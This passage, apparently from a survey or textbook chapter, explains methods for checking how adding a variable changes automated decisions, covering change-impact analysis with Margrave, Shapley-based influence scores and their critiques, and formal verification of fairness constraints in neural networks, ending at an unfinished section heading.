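*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) gives each group with a stake in the system its own set of norms. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where possession is illegal. The system can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The family's norms are to tell the parents but not the police. The manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report. The law's norms require a call to the police.

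The program arranges these norms as arguments that attack one another, and finds two sets of arguments without internal conflicts, one for calling the police and one against. It chooses between them using a ranking of values that puts legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, service to customers and health.

The result depends on how the program uses that ranking. If it compares the highest value in each set, the set with legality ranks higher and the house calls the police. If it compares the lowest, the sets tie, because health is the lowest value in both. Moving responsibility above legality would reverse the first result. Liao and colleagues assume that someone has supplied the ranking.

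*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao et al., 2023) describes a later version that postpones this choice. The program first looks for a resolution in the arguments as they stand, then combines the groups' norms and checks whether their joint knowledge provides one. It applies context-sensitive rules about which group takes precedence only if both steps fail. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) favours keeping the groups separate because this makes the overall set of norms more flexible. A new group can then join without anyone rewriting the other groups' norms, but someone must still decide when the new group takes precedence over the family, the manufacturer and the law.

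## Finding which decisions a new variable changes, and by how much

A guard condition or a strict ranking limits how a new variable can affect decisions, but designers also need to see which decisions it has changed. Model checking shows this only for written constraints. Change-impact analysis compares the old and new versions of a rule set and lists every situation in which their results differ.

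In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) present Margrave, a tool they built to find which decisions change when someone edits an access-control policy, a set of rules about who may read or alter which data. In their example, a company finds sensitive information on its public web page. An administrator quickly edits the policy and the information disappears from the page, but nobody knows what else the edit changed.

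### How Margrave compares two policies

Margrave treats each fact in a policy, such as "the user is a student" or "the action is assigning a grade", as a true-or-false variable. A policy can permit a request, deny it, or have no rule that applies to it. The comparison works as follows:

1. Margrave turns each policy into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that tests the variables in a fixed order and ends in a result. The diagram stores identical branches only once and skips a variable wherever it makes no difference.
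2. Users can rule out impossible combinations, such as someone who is both a student and a member of the faculty. Margrave gives these a fourth result, "excluded".
3. Margrave follows both diagrams at once and records the pair of results for each combination of variables. Four results for each version make 16 possible pairs, such as "deny, then permit".
4. It lists the combinations for which the two results differ.

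The two versions can have different variables. If the old policy never mentions a variable, its diagram skips that variable, so it gives the same result whether the variable is true or false.

Fisler and colleagues test this on a university's rules about grades. Faculty may view and assign both internal and external grades, and students may receive external ones. A programmer then adds teaching assistants and mistakenly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight changes, all from "no rule applies" to "permit". There are eight because an assistant can view or assign a grade, the grade can be internal or external, and the assistant may or may not also have the student role. Four of the changes involve external grades, which should be the faculty's responsibility. After the programmer corrects the rule, the listed changes involve only internal grades.

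Checking the property "students cannot assign external grades" exposes the same mistake, but Fisler and colleagues point out that organisations rarely manage to state all their requirements. Change-impact analysis needs only the two versions of the policy, so it can be used even when the stated requirements are incomplete.

Once people have seen the list, they can also state a constraint that the changes must satisfy. *The impact of adding TAs*, a Brown University tutorial for Margrave, shows how to check that no change involves external grades.

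Someone still has to recognise which changes are wrong. Fisler and colleagues think a vigilant user would notice the external grades immediately, but they report no trial with users. They admit that Margrave's rows of ones and zeros are not yet suitable for most people. The list of changes also leaves out any mistake that both versions share.

Fisler and colleagues also tried Margrave on Continue, a program that manages paper submission and review for academic conferences. Its policy has 50 variables, which allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, but the diagram needed only 1,268 nodes, or 817 after they excluded impossible combinations. Building it took about two seconds, and comparing two versions took two milliseconds. The comparison can therefore be fast, but they report only its speed and size, so we can't tell how many real mistakes it exposes.

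The diagram may also not be compact. Its size depends on the order in which it tests the variables, and in the worst case it grows exponentially with their number. Numerical data are a particular problem because the diagram would have to represent the values explicitly.

### A care robot with one new input

Fisler and colleagues did not apply their method to ethical rules. The following example, which is invented, extends it to them.

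A care robot enters a resident's room if the need is urgent or the resident has given consent. The designers then add the variable "asleep", because someone who agreed to a visit may not want it while sleeping. They intend the new rule to be "urgent, or consent and not asleep". A programmer who puts the brackets in the wrong place could instead write "urgent or consent, and not asleep":

- Old rule: urgent ∨ consent
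- Correct new rule: urgent ∨ (consent ∧ ¬asleep)
- Faulty new rule: (urgent ∨ consent) ∧ ¬asleep

Three true-or-false inputs give eight cases.

| Urgent | Consent | Asleep | Old rule | Correct new rule | Faulty new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out |
| No | No | Yes | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out |
| No | Yes | No | Enter | Enter | Enter |
| No | Yes | Yes | Enter | **Stay out** | **Stay out** |
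| Yes | No | No | Enter | Enter | Enter |
| Yes | No | Yes | Enter | Enter | **Stay out** |
| Yes | Yes | No | Enter | Enter | Enter |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Enter | Enter | **Stay out** |

The correct rule changes one case and the faulty rule changes three, two of them urgent. A decision diagram can combine the two urgent cases into one entry, "urgent and asleep, with or without consent". A nurse reading that entry can see that the robot would ignore an emergency, even if nobody had written a rule about emergencies.

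The list can't show whether the one intended change is right. For instance, if a resident has specifically agreed to be woken for medicine, the robot should go in. The designers could then add a variable for this consent and compare the versions again.

The same method works for encodings that use scores, as long as the inputs have few enough values to check every combination of them. The designers calculate the permitted options for each combination under both versions and list the differences. The earlier table of the smart home's decisions with and without the electricity charge is a small example.

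### Comparing two trained classifiers

When designers add a variable to a learned system, they usually retrain it, and retraining can change how the system uses all the old variables. Decisions may therefore change even in situations where the new variable has no effect.

Decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of tests to it, can be compared exactly. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) examines how to determine whether two trees always make the same predictions. Trees that look different can still do so, because applying tests in a different order can lead to the same predictions.

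A neural network has no comparable list of branches. Engineers can in principle give two networks the same input, subtract one output from the other, and use a solver to search for an input that makes the difference too large. The search becomes harder as the networks grow.

Running both versions of the system on recorded cases and listing their disagreements takes much less work than a proof, but it can miss disagreements. If a dangerous disagreement occurs in 3 of every 10,000 cases, a random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 74% chance of missing it.

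### Redrawing one input

Designers may also want to know how much a variable contributes to a system's decisions. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) proposes a family of measures for this. An investigator can use them without access to the system's code, and needs only a dataset of typical cases and the ability to choose the system's inputs and see its outputs.

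In one example, a removals company uses a program to help choose staff, and the program approves 20% of the women. Men in the data can lift heavier weights on average, so a simple correlation could not show whether the program uses gender or lifting ability. To find out, the investigator replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random draw from the dataset and leaves everything else unchanged. The approval rate stays the same. Doing this with lifting ability instead raises women's hiring by 20%, so the program uses lifting ability and not gender.

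In general, the investigator chooses a quantity of interest, Q, and measures how much it changes:

influence of input i = Q(original cases) − Q(cases with input i redrawn)

Q might be one person's result, the approval rate for a group, or the gap between two groups' approval rates. For one person, the investigator can also measure the probability that redrawing an input would change the decision.

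Unlike change-impact analysis, influence involves only the new system, comparing its decisions on real and altered inputs. If a programmer adds "asleep" but never uses it, and accidentally deletes the consent rule, the variable's influence is zero, yet the robot now refuses every visit that is not urgent.

### Influence of several inputs together

Redrawing one input at a time can miss influence completely. Suppose a classifier accepts only people who are old and have a high income. For a young person with a low income, the decision changes only if both inputs change. Datta and colleagues tested 19,537 people from US census data and found that, for more than half of them, no single input had any influence on the result.

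They therefore also measure the influence of sets of inputs. Take the rule "a or b" for someone with both true, and redraw each variable by tossing a fair coin:

| Redrawn | Chance that the decision changes |
|---|---|
| a only | 0, because b is still true |
| b only | 0, because a is still true |
| Both | 1/4, the chance that both become false |

The pair has an influence of 1/4, although neither variable has any on its own. Datta and colleagues divide the 1/4 between them using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players earns together. If the players join the group one by one, each adds some amount to its earnings. A player's share is the average of that amount over all possible orders of joining.

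Here, the inputs are the players, and a set's influence is its earnings. Whichever of a and b comes first adds 0 and the other adds 1/4, so each variable's average over the two orders is (0 + 1/4) / 2 = 1/8.

For n inputs, where v(S) is the influence of the set S, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The part with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

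Datta and colleagues choose this formula because it is the only one under which inputs with the same effect get equal shares, the shares add up to the influence of the whole set, and an input that contributes more in one setting than in another gets a larger share there. They acknowledge that other formulas may suit some purposes better. The Banzhaf index, for example, gives every set of other inputs the same weight.

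### Experiments with income and arrests

Datta and colleagues trained classifiers on two datasets. They used the census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and a survey of Americans born between 1980 and 1984 to predict whether someone had been arrested. The classifiers were built for experiments and were not in actual use.

They trained each classifier with and without gender as an input, so the results also show what happens when someone adds the variable. These are the figures for logistic regression, the simplest of the four kinds of classifier they tried:

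| Classifier | Correlation between gender and the prediction | Influence of gender |
|---|---|---|
| Income, without gender | 0.215 | 0 |
| Income, with gender | 0.218 | 0.036 |
| Arrests, without gender | 0.253 | 0 |
| Arrests, with gender | 0.265 | 0.135 |

The correlations are nearly the same with and without gender as an input, because other inputs already carry information about it. Only the influence measure clearly detects the addition. But a classifier can treat men and women differently even when gender has zero influence. In the census data, marital status had more influence on the gap between the sexes than sex did.

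Datta and colleagues also tested whether the measure responds to discrimination by introducing it deliberately. They assigned people random ZIP codes and rejected everyone in the protected group who lived in certain ones. As they increased the proportion of these ZIP codes, the influence of gender rose almost linearly.

Shapley shares can also help explain an individual result. In the census data, the classifier predicted a low income for a man with capital gains of over $14,000, even though only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. The largest contributions came from his marital status, family relationship and education, although he might have blamed his ethnicity or his Vietnamese origin. In the arrest data, the classifier predicted that a man with no history of drugs or smoking had been arrested, mainly because of his race, birth year and gender.

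Exact Shapley values generally take too long to calculate, so Datta and colleagues estimated them from random samples. With 37,000 samples, the chance of an error of 0.01 or more was below 5%. An individual report took 7 to 9 seconds for three of the classifiers, and 42 minutes for the slowest.

### How an average can hide an emergency

An average can hide a faulty rule, as the care robot example shows. Suppose 1 visit in 1,000 is urgent, residents have consented to half of all visits and are asleep for 30%, and the three are independent. Redrawing "asleep" changes its value with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Under the correct rule, that change alters the decision only for visits that are not urgent and have consent, whereas under the faulty rule it does so for any visit that is urgent or has consent.

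| | Correct new rule | Faulty new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in which "asleep" can change the decision | 49.95% | 50.05% |
| Average influence of "asleep" | 0.2098 | 0.2102 |
| Urgent visits the robot refuses | None | 30% |

The two influences differ by 0.0004, far less than the experiments' sampling error of 0.01. An investigator who compared the averages would probably conclude that the rules were equally good, but the list of changed cases would show the fault immediately.

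Looking only at urgent visits helps, but the investigator still has to choose the right measure. Under the faulty rule, the robot enters in 70% of urgent cases. Redrawing "asleep" wakes some residents and puts others to sleep, so the entry rate is still 70% and the influence on the group's rate is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. Two other measures reveal the problem:

- The probability that redrawing "asleep" changes the decision is 42% in urgent cases, but zero under the correct rule.
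- Setting "asleep" to false for everyone raises the entry rate from 70% to 100%.

Datta and colleagues allow replacing an input with a fixed default in this way. Doing so is especially useful for a new variable if the new system behaves like the old one at the default value, as both versions of the robot do when the resident is awake. In that case, the investigator measures the difference from the old decisions.

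Results for small groups are also harder to publish accurately. Datta and colleagues add random noise to avoid revealing information about individuals. In their measure of the gap between groups, this noise would almost never matter for the 27,816 white people in the census data, but for the smallest racial category, with 271 people, it would exceed the level they considered acceptable about 13% of the time.

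### Scores that rank irrelevant inputs first

Shapley values are now widely used in machine learning, mainly through SHAP, a tool that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP calculates these scores from the average output when some inputs are fixed at their actual values and the others vary. If the inputs are independent, the exact scores equal Datta and colleagues' shares for an individual result, so an objection to one applies to the other. For "a or b", the average output is 3/4 with nothing fixed and 1 once either variable is fixed as true. The increase of 1/4 is split equally, so each variable again gets 1/8.

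In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue that these scores can be seriously misleading. They compare the scores with a logical test, in which an input is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that guarantees the decision. A set guarantees the decision if keeping its inputs at their actual values produces that decision whatever values the other inputs take. It is minimal if removing any input would lose the guarantee. An input that is irrelevant to one decision may still matter to others by the same system.

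The paper's example has four inputs. As an illustration, suppose a robot calls a nurse if quiet mode is off and exactly one of three sensors has been triggered. Quiet mode is currently off and no sensor has been triggered, so the robot does not call.

| Input | Would changing it alone make the robot call? | Shapley score |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet mode | No | 0.172 |
| Each of the three sensors | Yes | −0.120 |

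Quiet mode has the largest score in absolute value, although it is irrelevant here because, with no sensor triggered, the robot stays silent whether quiet mode is on or off. The score arises because the formula also covers situations in which sensors have been triggered. The robot calls in 3 of the 16 possible combinations, and all 3 are among the 8 with quiet mode off. Knowing that quiet mode is off therefore doubles the average chance of a call, from 3/16 to 3/8.

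Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every function of four true-or-false inputs except the two whose output never changes, 65,534 in total. Each function has 16 possible cases. The percentages of cases below are calculated from their counts.

| Problem | Functions with at least one such case | Proportion of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input scores above a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
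| A relevant input scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant input has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The problem therefore affects many functions but a much smaller share of individual cases. The figures also give every possible function equal weight, although real designers do not choose their rules at random. Differences in sign do not fully explain the problem, because in 11.65% of the functions an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one with a score of the same sign. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of variables, but it does not establish how such functions are distributed.

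The later published version, *Explainability is Not a Game*, has an example that matters for comparing versions. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will do. It predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 4 or 7 if they study arts, depending on whether they come from an urban household, and 0 if they study anything else. A second version changes only the 4 and 7, to 2 and 3. These are the scores for an honours student from an urban household who studies science:

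| Version | Honours | Urban household | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of 4 and 7 | 0 | 0.083 | −0.500 |
| Predictions of 2 and 3 | 0.278 | 0.028 | −0.222 |

Both versions predict 1 for her solely because she is an honours student. That fact scores zero in the first version and has the highest score in the second, although nothing about her own prediction has changed. Designers who compared only the scores before and after an update could waste time investigating a decision that the update did not affect.

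### Replies and corrected scores

A Shapley score can be a correct average of an input's contributions over many hypothetical situations. But someone who wants to know which fact to change in this situation needs relevance, and could easily mistake the score for an answer. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that an irrelevant input never belongs to a smallest set of changes that produces a different result. This is their response to the objection that Shapley scores and relevance measure different things and so have no reason to agree.

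Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends imperfect methods more generally, arguing that cases in which a method misleads people do not show that it does more harm than good, just as an electric shock from a toaster is no reason to give up toasters. In the author's experience, different methods usually give a similar picture of a model. For a linear model, an input's SHAP score is its weight times its value, minus the input's average effect.

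That defence is weakest for the systems discussed here. The post acknowledges that interpretation becomes harder when inputs interact, and ethical rules with exceptions depend on such interactions. In the care robot's correct rule, "asleep" matters only when there is consent and no urgent need.

Other work tries to repair the scores. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the quantity that SHAP puts into Shapley's formula, not to the formula itself. It also notes that measures based on alternatives to the Shapley value can give unsatisfactory results. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes a new definition of the scores and identifies kinds of classifier for which they are practical to calculate.

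*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) explains the correction, which replaces the average output with a value of 1 for a set of inputs if fixing their values guarantees the decision, and 0 if it does not. Shapley's formula then divides the credit as before, and an input now scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the nurse-calling example, only the three sensors together guarantee that the robot stays silent, so each scores 1/3 and quiet mode scores 0. In the college example, honours status scores 1 and the other facts score 0.

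Létoffé and colleagues also describe nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores, and compare its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets. They measure agreement among the highest-ranked inputs from 0 to 1 (identical rankings). Average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies iris flowers, about a third for the census data, and 0 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which fits the digit results but not the iris results. The two tools took broadly similar amounts of time, and nuSHAP was faster on the digits.

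For complex classifiers, however, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases. If the sample contains no urgent visit to a sleeping resident, nuSHAP could give "urgent" or "asleep" a score of zero even though that input is relevant under the full rule.

There is probably no fast method that can determine whether an input is relevant in every case. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that this problem is NP-hard even for some very simple kinds of classifier, so such a method would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast solution. A score that is zero only for irrelevant inputs would reveal relevance, so it must be at least as hard to calculate. Ordinary Shapley values are also NP-hard to calculate exactly in general, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), which adds that they can be sensitive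 to correlations between inputs and can conflict with intuitive ideas about causes.

Designers of a robot with three yes-or-no inputs don't need estimated scores, because they can list all eight cases. With hundreds of inputs, they may have to use such scores to decide which combinations to test first. Even if "asleep" gets a low score, they should still test the emergency cases.

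## Proving that a variable cannot change the decision

A low influence score cannot rule out a rare case in which a variable decides the outcome, and for some variables designers want certainty. For example, a hospital program might need a patient's age to calculate a dose, although its designers have promised that age will never affect who gets a bed. The independence constraint, one of the four kinds of design constraint, expresses that promise. For every x and every two values z and z′:

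f(x, z) = f(x, z′)

The constraint doesn't require good decisions, since a program that gives nobody a bed satisfies it. It doesn't preserve the old decisions either, because a retrained system can ignore age and still treat every patient differently from before. To preserve them, designers must also show that the new system matches the old one at a single value of z, such as age 40. If f′(x, 40) = f(x) for every x, and age never changes the output of f′, then f′(x, z) = f(x) for every x and z.

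### Why the check compares two runs

A violation of the independence constraint always involves at least two runs. If the program refuses a bed to a 70-year-old, an investigator has to run it again with only the age changed to see whether the decision changes. A monitor limited to real decisions would need two patients who differ only in age.

Computer security has a similar requirement called noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. Later researchers applied the idea to secret data. A program protects a secret input if changing that input never changes the public output. In the independence constraint, z is the secret and the decision is the public output, so someone who knows x learns nothing more about z from the decision.

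Most checking tools look for a fault in one run, so researchers often join two copies of a program and check them as one program. Huang, Hong and Yu do this for neural networks with a tool called PyFair, described in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025). Both copies receive the same x but different values of z, and an extra output is 1 if their decisions differ. They prove that the original network violates the constraint exactly when some input makes this output 1.

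The constraint also covers every possible x, including combinations that no dataset contains. Huang and colleagues took random samples of bank customers and changed their ages at random. This changed no decisions in four networks, but a directed search found a violation in each of them.

Ordinary robustness checkers do not solve the problem, because they prove only that small changes around one given input leave the decision unchanged. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) points out that widening the range of changes to cover the whole input space would require the network to make the same decision about everybody.

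### Libra and Fairify

The networks in this research consist mostly of neurons that add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. A neuron that outputs 0 is inactive. For a given pattern of active and inactive neurons, the check needs only linear arithmetic, but n neurons have 2ⁿ possible patterns, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons.

Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, reduce this number by dividing up the input space. Their tool, Libra, relies on a simple idea, which they illustrate with a network that refuses credit to people over 60 who request more than 10,000:

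1. Find all the inputs that lead to approval and all those that lead to refusal.
2. Drop the age from both lists and keep only the amounts. Approval is possible for any amount, and refusal for any amount above 10,000.
3. Look for amounts that are on both lists. Here these are the amounts above 10,000, so age can change the decision for those requests.

To make this practical, Libra splits the amounts into ranges, but never the ages. It keeps splitting until each range leaves only a few neurons that could be either active or inactive, and it sets aside any range that still has too many at a minimum width. In an example with four hidden neurons and amounts scaled from 0 to 1, age made no difference below 0.54 and did make a difference from 0.54 to 0.75. Libra set aside the top quarter. It calculates the share of amounts in each range as if all amounts were equally likely, unless users supply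 real frequencies. According to Kim and colleagues, Libra takes several hours on a network with 20 hidden neurons.

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) also divides the input space, then shrinks the network separately for each part. For instance, in the part that covers people who work 20 to 40 hours a week, it can delete a neuron that becomes active only above 60 hours, without changing any decision. It then gives two copies of each smaller network to a solver, which returns a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, neither.

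If the network is still too large to verify, Fairify can delete neurons that were almost always inactive in simulations. The proof then applies only to the reduced network, which the developers can deploy instead of the original. Developers can also ask narrower questions, such as whether race can change the decision for salespeople who finished high school and work more than 50 hours a week.

Biswas and Rajan tried Fairify on 25 networks. According to Zhang and Sun's *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), Fairify found violations in 19, was inconclusive on 6, and proved the constraint for none.

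### What size of network is within reach

Kim and colleagues' tool, FairQuant, handles much larger networks because it calculates with ranges instead of exact values. For a given region of the input space, it computes the range of scores women could get and the range men could get. If both ranges are on the same side of the pass mark, gender cannot change any decision in that region. If they are on opposite sides, gender changes every decision there. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the region and repeats the check on each part.

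In the FairQuant paper's example, a network judges job applicants by interview score (1 to 5), gender, and years of experience (0 to 5). That gives 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. FairQuant first proves that gender makes no difference for interview scores of 4 and 5, which cover 12 pairs, or 40%. It then proves the same for a score of 3, which covers another 20%. The remaining pairs include a violation, in which a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience passes and an otherwise identical man fails.

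They tested 32 networks that predict whether bank customers will accept an offer, whether borrowers are a credit risk, whether people earn over $50,000, or whether defendants will reoffend. FairQuant finished every one within its 30-minute limit and found violations in all 32. Four of the results show how much the networks differ:

| Prediction and variable tested | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Time | Variable proved irrelevant | Variable proved decisive | Undecided |
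|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, age | 20 | 124 | 1.24 s | 99.80% | 0% | 0.19% |
| Income, gender | 13 | 128 | 4 min | 19.12% | 0% | 80.87% |
| Income, gender | 13 | 200 | 8 min | 24.79% | 0% | 75.20% |
| Reoffending, race | 6 | 10,000 | 101 s | 97.59% | 2.40% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of all possible inputs, not of real people. A region counts as "decisive" only if the variable changes every decision in it, so the second network's decisive share is 0% even though FairQuant found 71,012 violations.

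The number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard the proof will be. The network with 10,000 neurons has only six inputs, and a network with 24 neurons trained on the same data gave nearly the same percentages. The larger network had probably learned a pattern as simple as the smaller one's.

A complete proof is much harder to get than a percentage. Huang and colleagues made five credit networks that ignore age by setting all weights from the age input to 0, so inspecting those weights is enough to show that age has no effect. PyFair instead runs a network on a real input, records which neurons are active, and uses a solver to look for inputs that produce a different pattern. To prove that age cannot change the decision, it has to exhaust all the patterns. With a limit of 1,800 seconds, it completed the proof in 1,798 seconds for the network with 9 hidden neurons and in 40 seconds for the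 one with 10, but ran out of time on those with 50, 100 and 124.

PyFair is better at finding violations. It found them in 15 of 17 paired networks when it could vary several protected attributes at once, such as race, age and sex. Retraining three other networks to reduce discrimination had lowered the sampled rate of violations from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%, but PyFair still found at least one violation in each. In one of the 17 networks, PyFair ended its search without finding any violations. Kim and colleagues had found 77 involving age in the same benchmark network, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a variable cannot change the decision.

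Checkers can now measure how far a network with 10,000 hidden neurons satisfies the constraint, provided it has few inputs. Attempts to prove the constraint completely can still fail for a trained network with 50 neurons. Other kinds of classifier need their own methods. For example, in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the regions in which changing a few chosen features can flip the output of a group of decision trees.

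It is easier to prove that a variable makes no difference for one particular person. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tried this on two income networks with 24 and 50 hidden neurons, and proved it for 89% and 87% of people in under a second each. When they also let the person's other inputs vary slightly, the shares fell to 22% and 27% at the widest setting.

If the variable has only a few possible values, a system can check each person's case without a solver. It runs the program once for every value and refers the case to a human if the decisions differ. This stops a violation from taking effect unnoticed, but it gives no guarantee about future cases.

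### Discrimination clusters

A violation shows that at least two versions of a person get different decisions, but not how widely the results vary. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) measures this variation by giving a network every combination of protected attributes for the same person, sorting the resulting scores into bands 5 percentage points wide, and counting the bands that contain a score. If this count, k, is 1, the attributes make little difference.

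The tool HyFair first uses a solver to find two versions of a person whose scores differ by more than 5 points. It then searches at random around that case for one with a higher k. The tests covered 20 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, trained on the income and bank data. The solver had up to 100 seconds and the random search had four hours.

One income network had 90 combinations of protected attributes. In an average run, HyFair found 2,245 violations, about four of which reached a k of 19 out of 20. In those cases, people with the same job, education and working hours could score below 10% or above 90%, depending only on their protected attributes. Such cases are a good place to start repairs. After Akash and colleagues retrained the network using what they had learned from them, violations fell to about 770.

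HyFair found more violations than Fairify on 17 of the 20 networks, but its negative results are less reliable. Akash and colleagues describe two of the bank networks as certified because HyFair found no violations, yet in their own results Fairify found violations in both. The 5-point tolerance may explain part of the disagreement. Scores of 49% and 51% fall within it but lead to different decisions if the pass mark is 50%.

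### Training and repairing networks

Zhang and Sun try to keep the constraint true throughout training instead of checking a finished network. They start with a network whose weights are all close to zero, so that it barely responds to any input, and use Fairify to prove that it satisfies the constraint. These proofs took 2.3 to 38.1 minutes for networks with 124 hidden neurons across six datasets. During training, they randomly replace some people's protected attribute with another value, at a rate chosen so that the updates should not make the network depend on that attribute.

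Changing the protected attribute altered none of the trained networks' decisions on the test data. On a dataset about law students, changing gender had altered 74.4% of an ordinary network's predictions. The new method removed this effect, and accuracy fell from 84.41% to 84.40%. The largest loss of accuracy was on the reoffending data, from 72.53% to 67.75%. Training took about 2% longer than usual on the income data, and the method also ran on a network with about 8.4 million parameters.

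Zhang and Sun's theorem about updates holds only on average, so it does not formally prove the final networks, although they regard them as proved. Suppose a network scores people by x + wz, with w starting at 0, and each update raises or lowers w by 0.01 with equal probability. The average change is zero, but after one update w is either 0.01 or −0.01, so z can change whether someone close to the pass mark passes. More training data makes a large change less likely but not impossible. Zhang and Sun ran the verifier only on the starting networks, so the evidence for the trained ones comes from tests.

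In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) give a narrower guarantee, which covers only 100 chosen people. They adjust a trained network until every version of each of these people gets the same decision. They first narrow the range of values that can reach the last layer, then use a solver to find the smallest change to that layer that keeps each person's whole range on one side of the pass mark. Across the full datasets, where they have no proof, they measured a fall in average violations from 10.56% to 0.43%. A repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points.

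Designers can also get a complete guarantee without a proof tool by giving the network the same value of z for everyone, such as age 40, so that the real value can't affect the decision. Deleting the variable before training has the same effect. Both methods satisfy the formula for a network of any size, but neither removes the information that other inputs carry about z.

### A postcode that stands in for a group

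Suppose a city uses a program to choose which residents get a free health visit. The city has 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and they live in two postcodes:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 |
| Group B | 20 | 80 |

The program never receives anyone's group, and it sends a visitor to everyone in the North. It satisfies the independence constraint, but it visits 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 percentage points. If it had used the group directly and visited only group A, the gap would have been 100 points, so deleting the variable reduced the gap by 40 points.

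The postcode is a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a forbidden one. Noninterference does not prevent this, since it only ensures that the decision reveals nothing beyond what the permitted inputs reveal. Urban and colleagues note that a first name can likewise be a proxy for gender. They add that deleting gender from the inputs doesn't help if the training data include too few women for the network to be accurate for women.

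### Stronger requirements

Several other requirements could detect the problem with the postcode. They differ in what they change, what they hold fixed and what designers have to know.

| Requirement | Test | Result for the health visits | What designers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the group | Change the group and keep the postcode | Satisfied | The program |
| Independence from the postcode | Change the postcode | Violated | A list of proxies |
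| Limit on net preference | Apply one rule to both groups and compare their success rates | A gap of 60 points | Data on each group |
| Limit on proxy use | Look for a step that reveals the group and affects the decision | The postcode, unless someone approves its use | Data on each group, and a judgement |
| Counterfactual fairness | Change the group and everything that follows from it | Depends on why people live where they do | A causal model |

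The simplest option is to require that the decision be independent of the postcode, and Urban and colleagues designed Libra so that users can choose a proxy as the variable to test. But this requirement forbids every use of the postcode, including legitimate ones. If the North had just flooded and the visits were to check for injuries, the postcode would be the main evidence of need.

Net preference comes from *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which also measures direct use, meaning how many people would get a different decision if only their group changed. In the health visit example, direct use is zero and net preference is 80 − 20 = 60 points.

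The experiments show why designers need to measure both direct use of race and net preference. Randomly shuffling the race column in the training data often reduced direct use about as well as other methods, but it did not greatly reduce net preference. Adding training examples for which a change of race could flip the prediction reduced both. The calculation becomes impractical with many continuous inputs. Dividing each of 11 inputs into 10 intervals, for example, creates 10¹¹ regions to handle.

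A limit on proxy use applies to the steps inside a program. In 2017, Anupam Datta and colleagues defined proxy use as the use of an intermediate result that is closely associated with a protected attribute and influences the decision. Designers set one threshold for the association and another for the influence, and a person decides whether any use above both is justified. The check requires data on where each group lives, but not an explanation of why they live there.

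Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group and their life had changed accordingly. To check this for someone in group A who lives in the North, designers estimate the person's background circumstances from known facts, change the group, work out where the person would then have lived, and run the program again. This requires an explanation of how group membership affects where people live.

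Suppose belonging to a group affects where people can live. Each group has 100 people, ranked by how strongly they want to live in the North. The top 80 in group A live there, but only the top 20 in group B do. If someone picked at random from group A's top 80 had held the same rank in group B, they would have had a 25% chance (20/80) of still living in the North. The program would therefore have refused them a visit with a probability of 75%, which violates counterfactual fairness.

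Now suppose a person's group has no effect on where they live, and both depend on where their grandparents settled. Changing the person's group would then leave their postcode unchanged, so the same program would satisfy counterfactual fairness. The table of residents fits both explanations, so checking the program cannot determine which is right.

The term "counterfactual fairness" can also mislead, because Tumlin and colleagues use it for the simpler test, which changes the protected attribute and keeps all other inputs the same. Kim and colleagues treat that test as a non-probabilistic form of counterfactual fairness. The health visit program passes the simpler test.

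### When the program needs the forbidden variable

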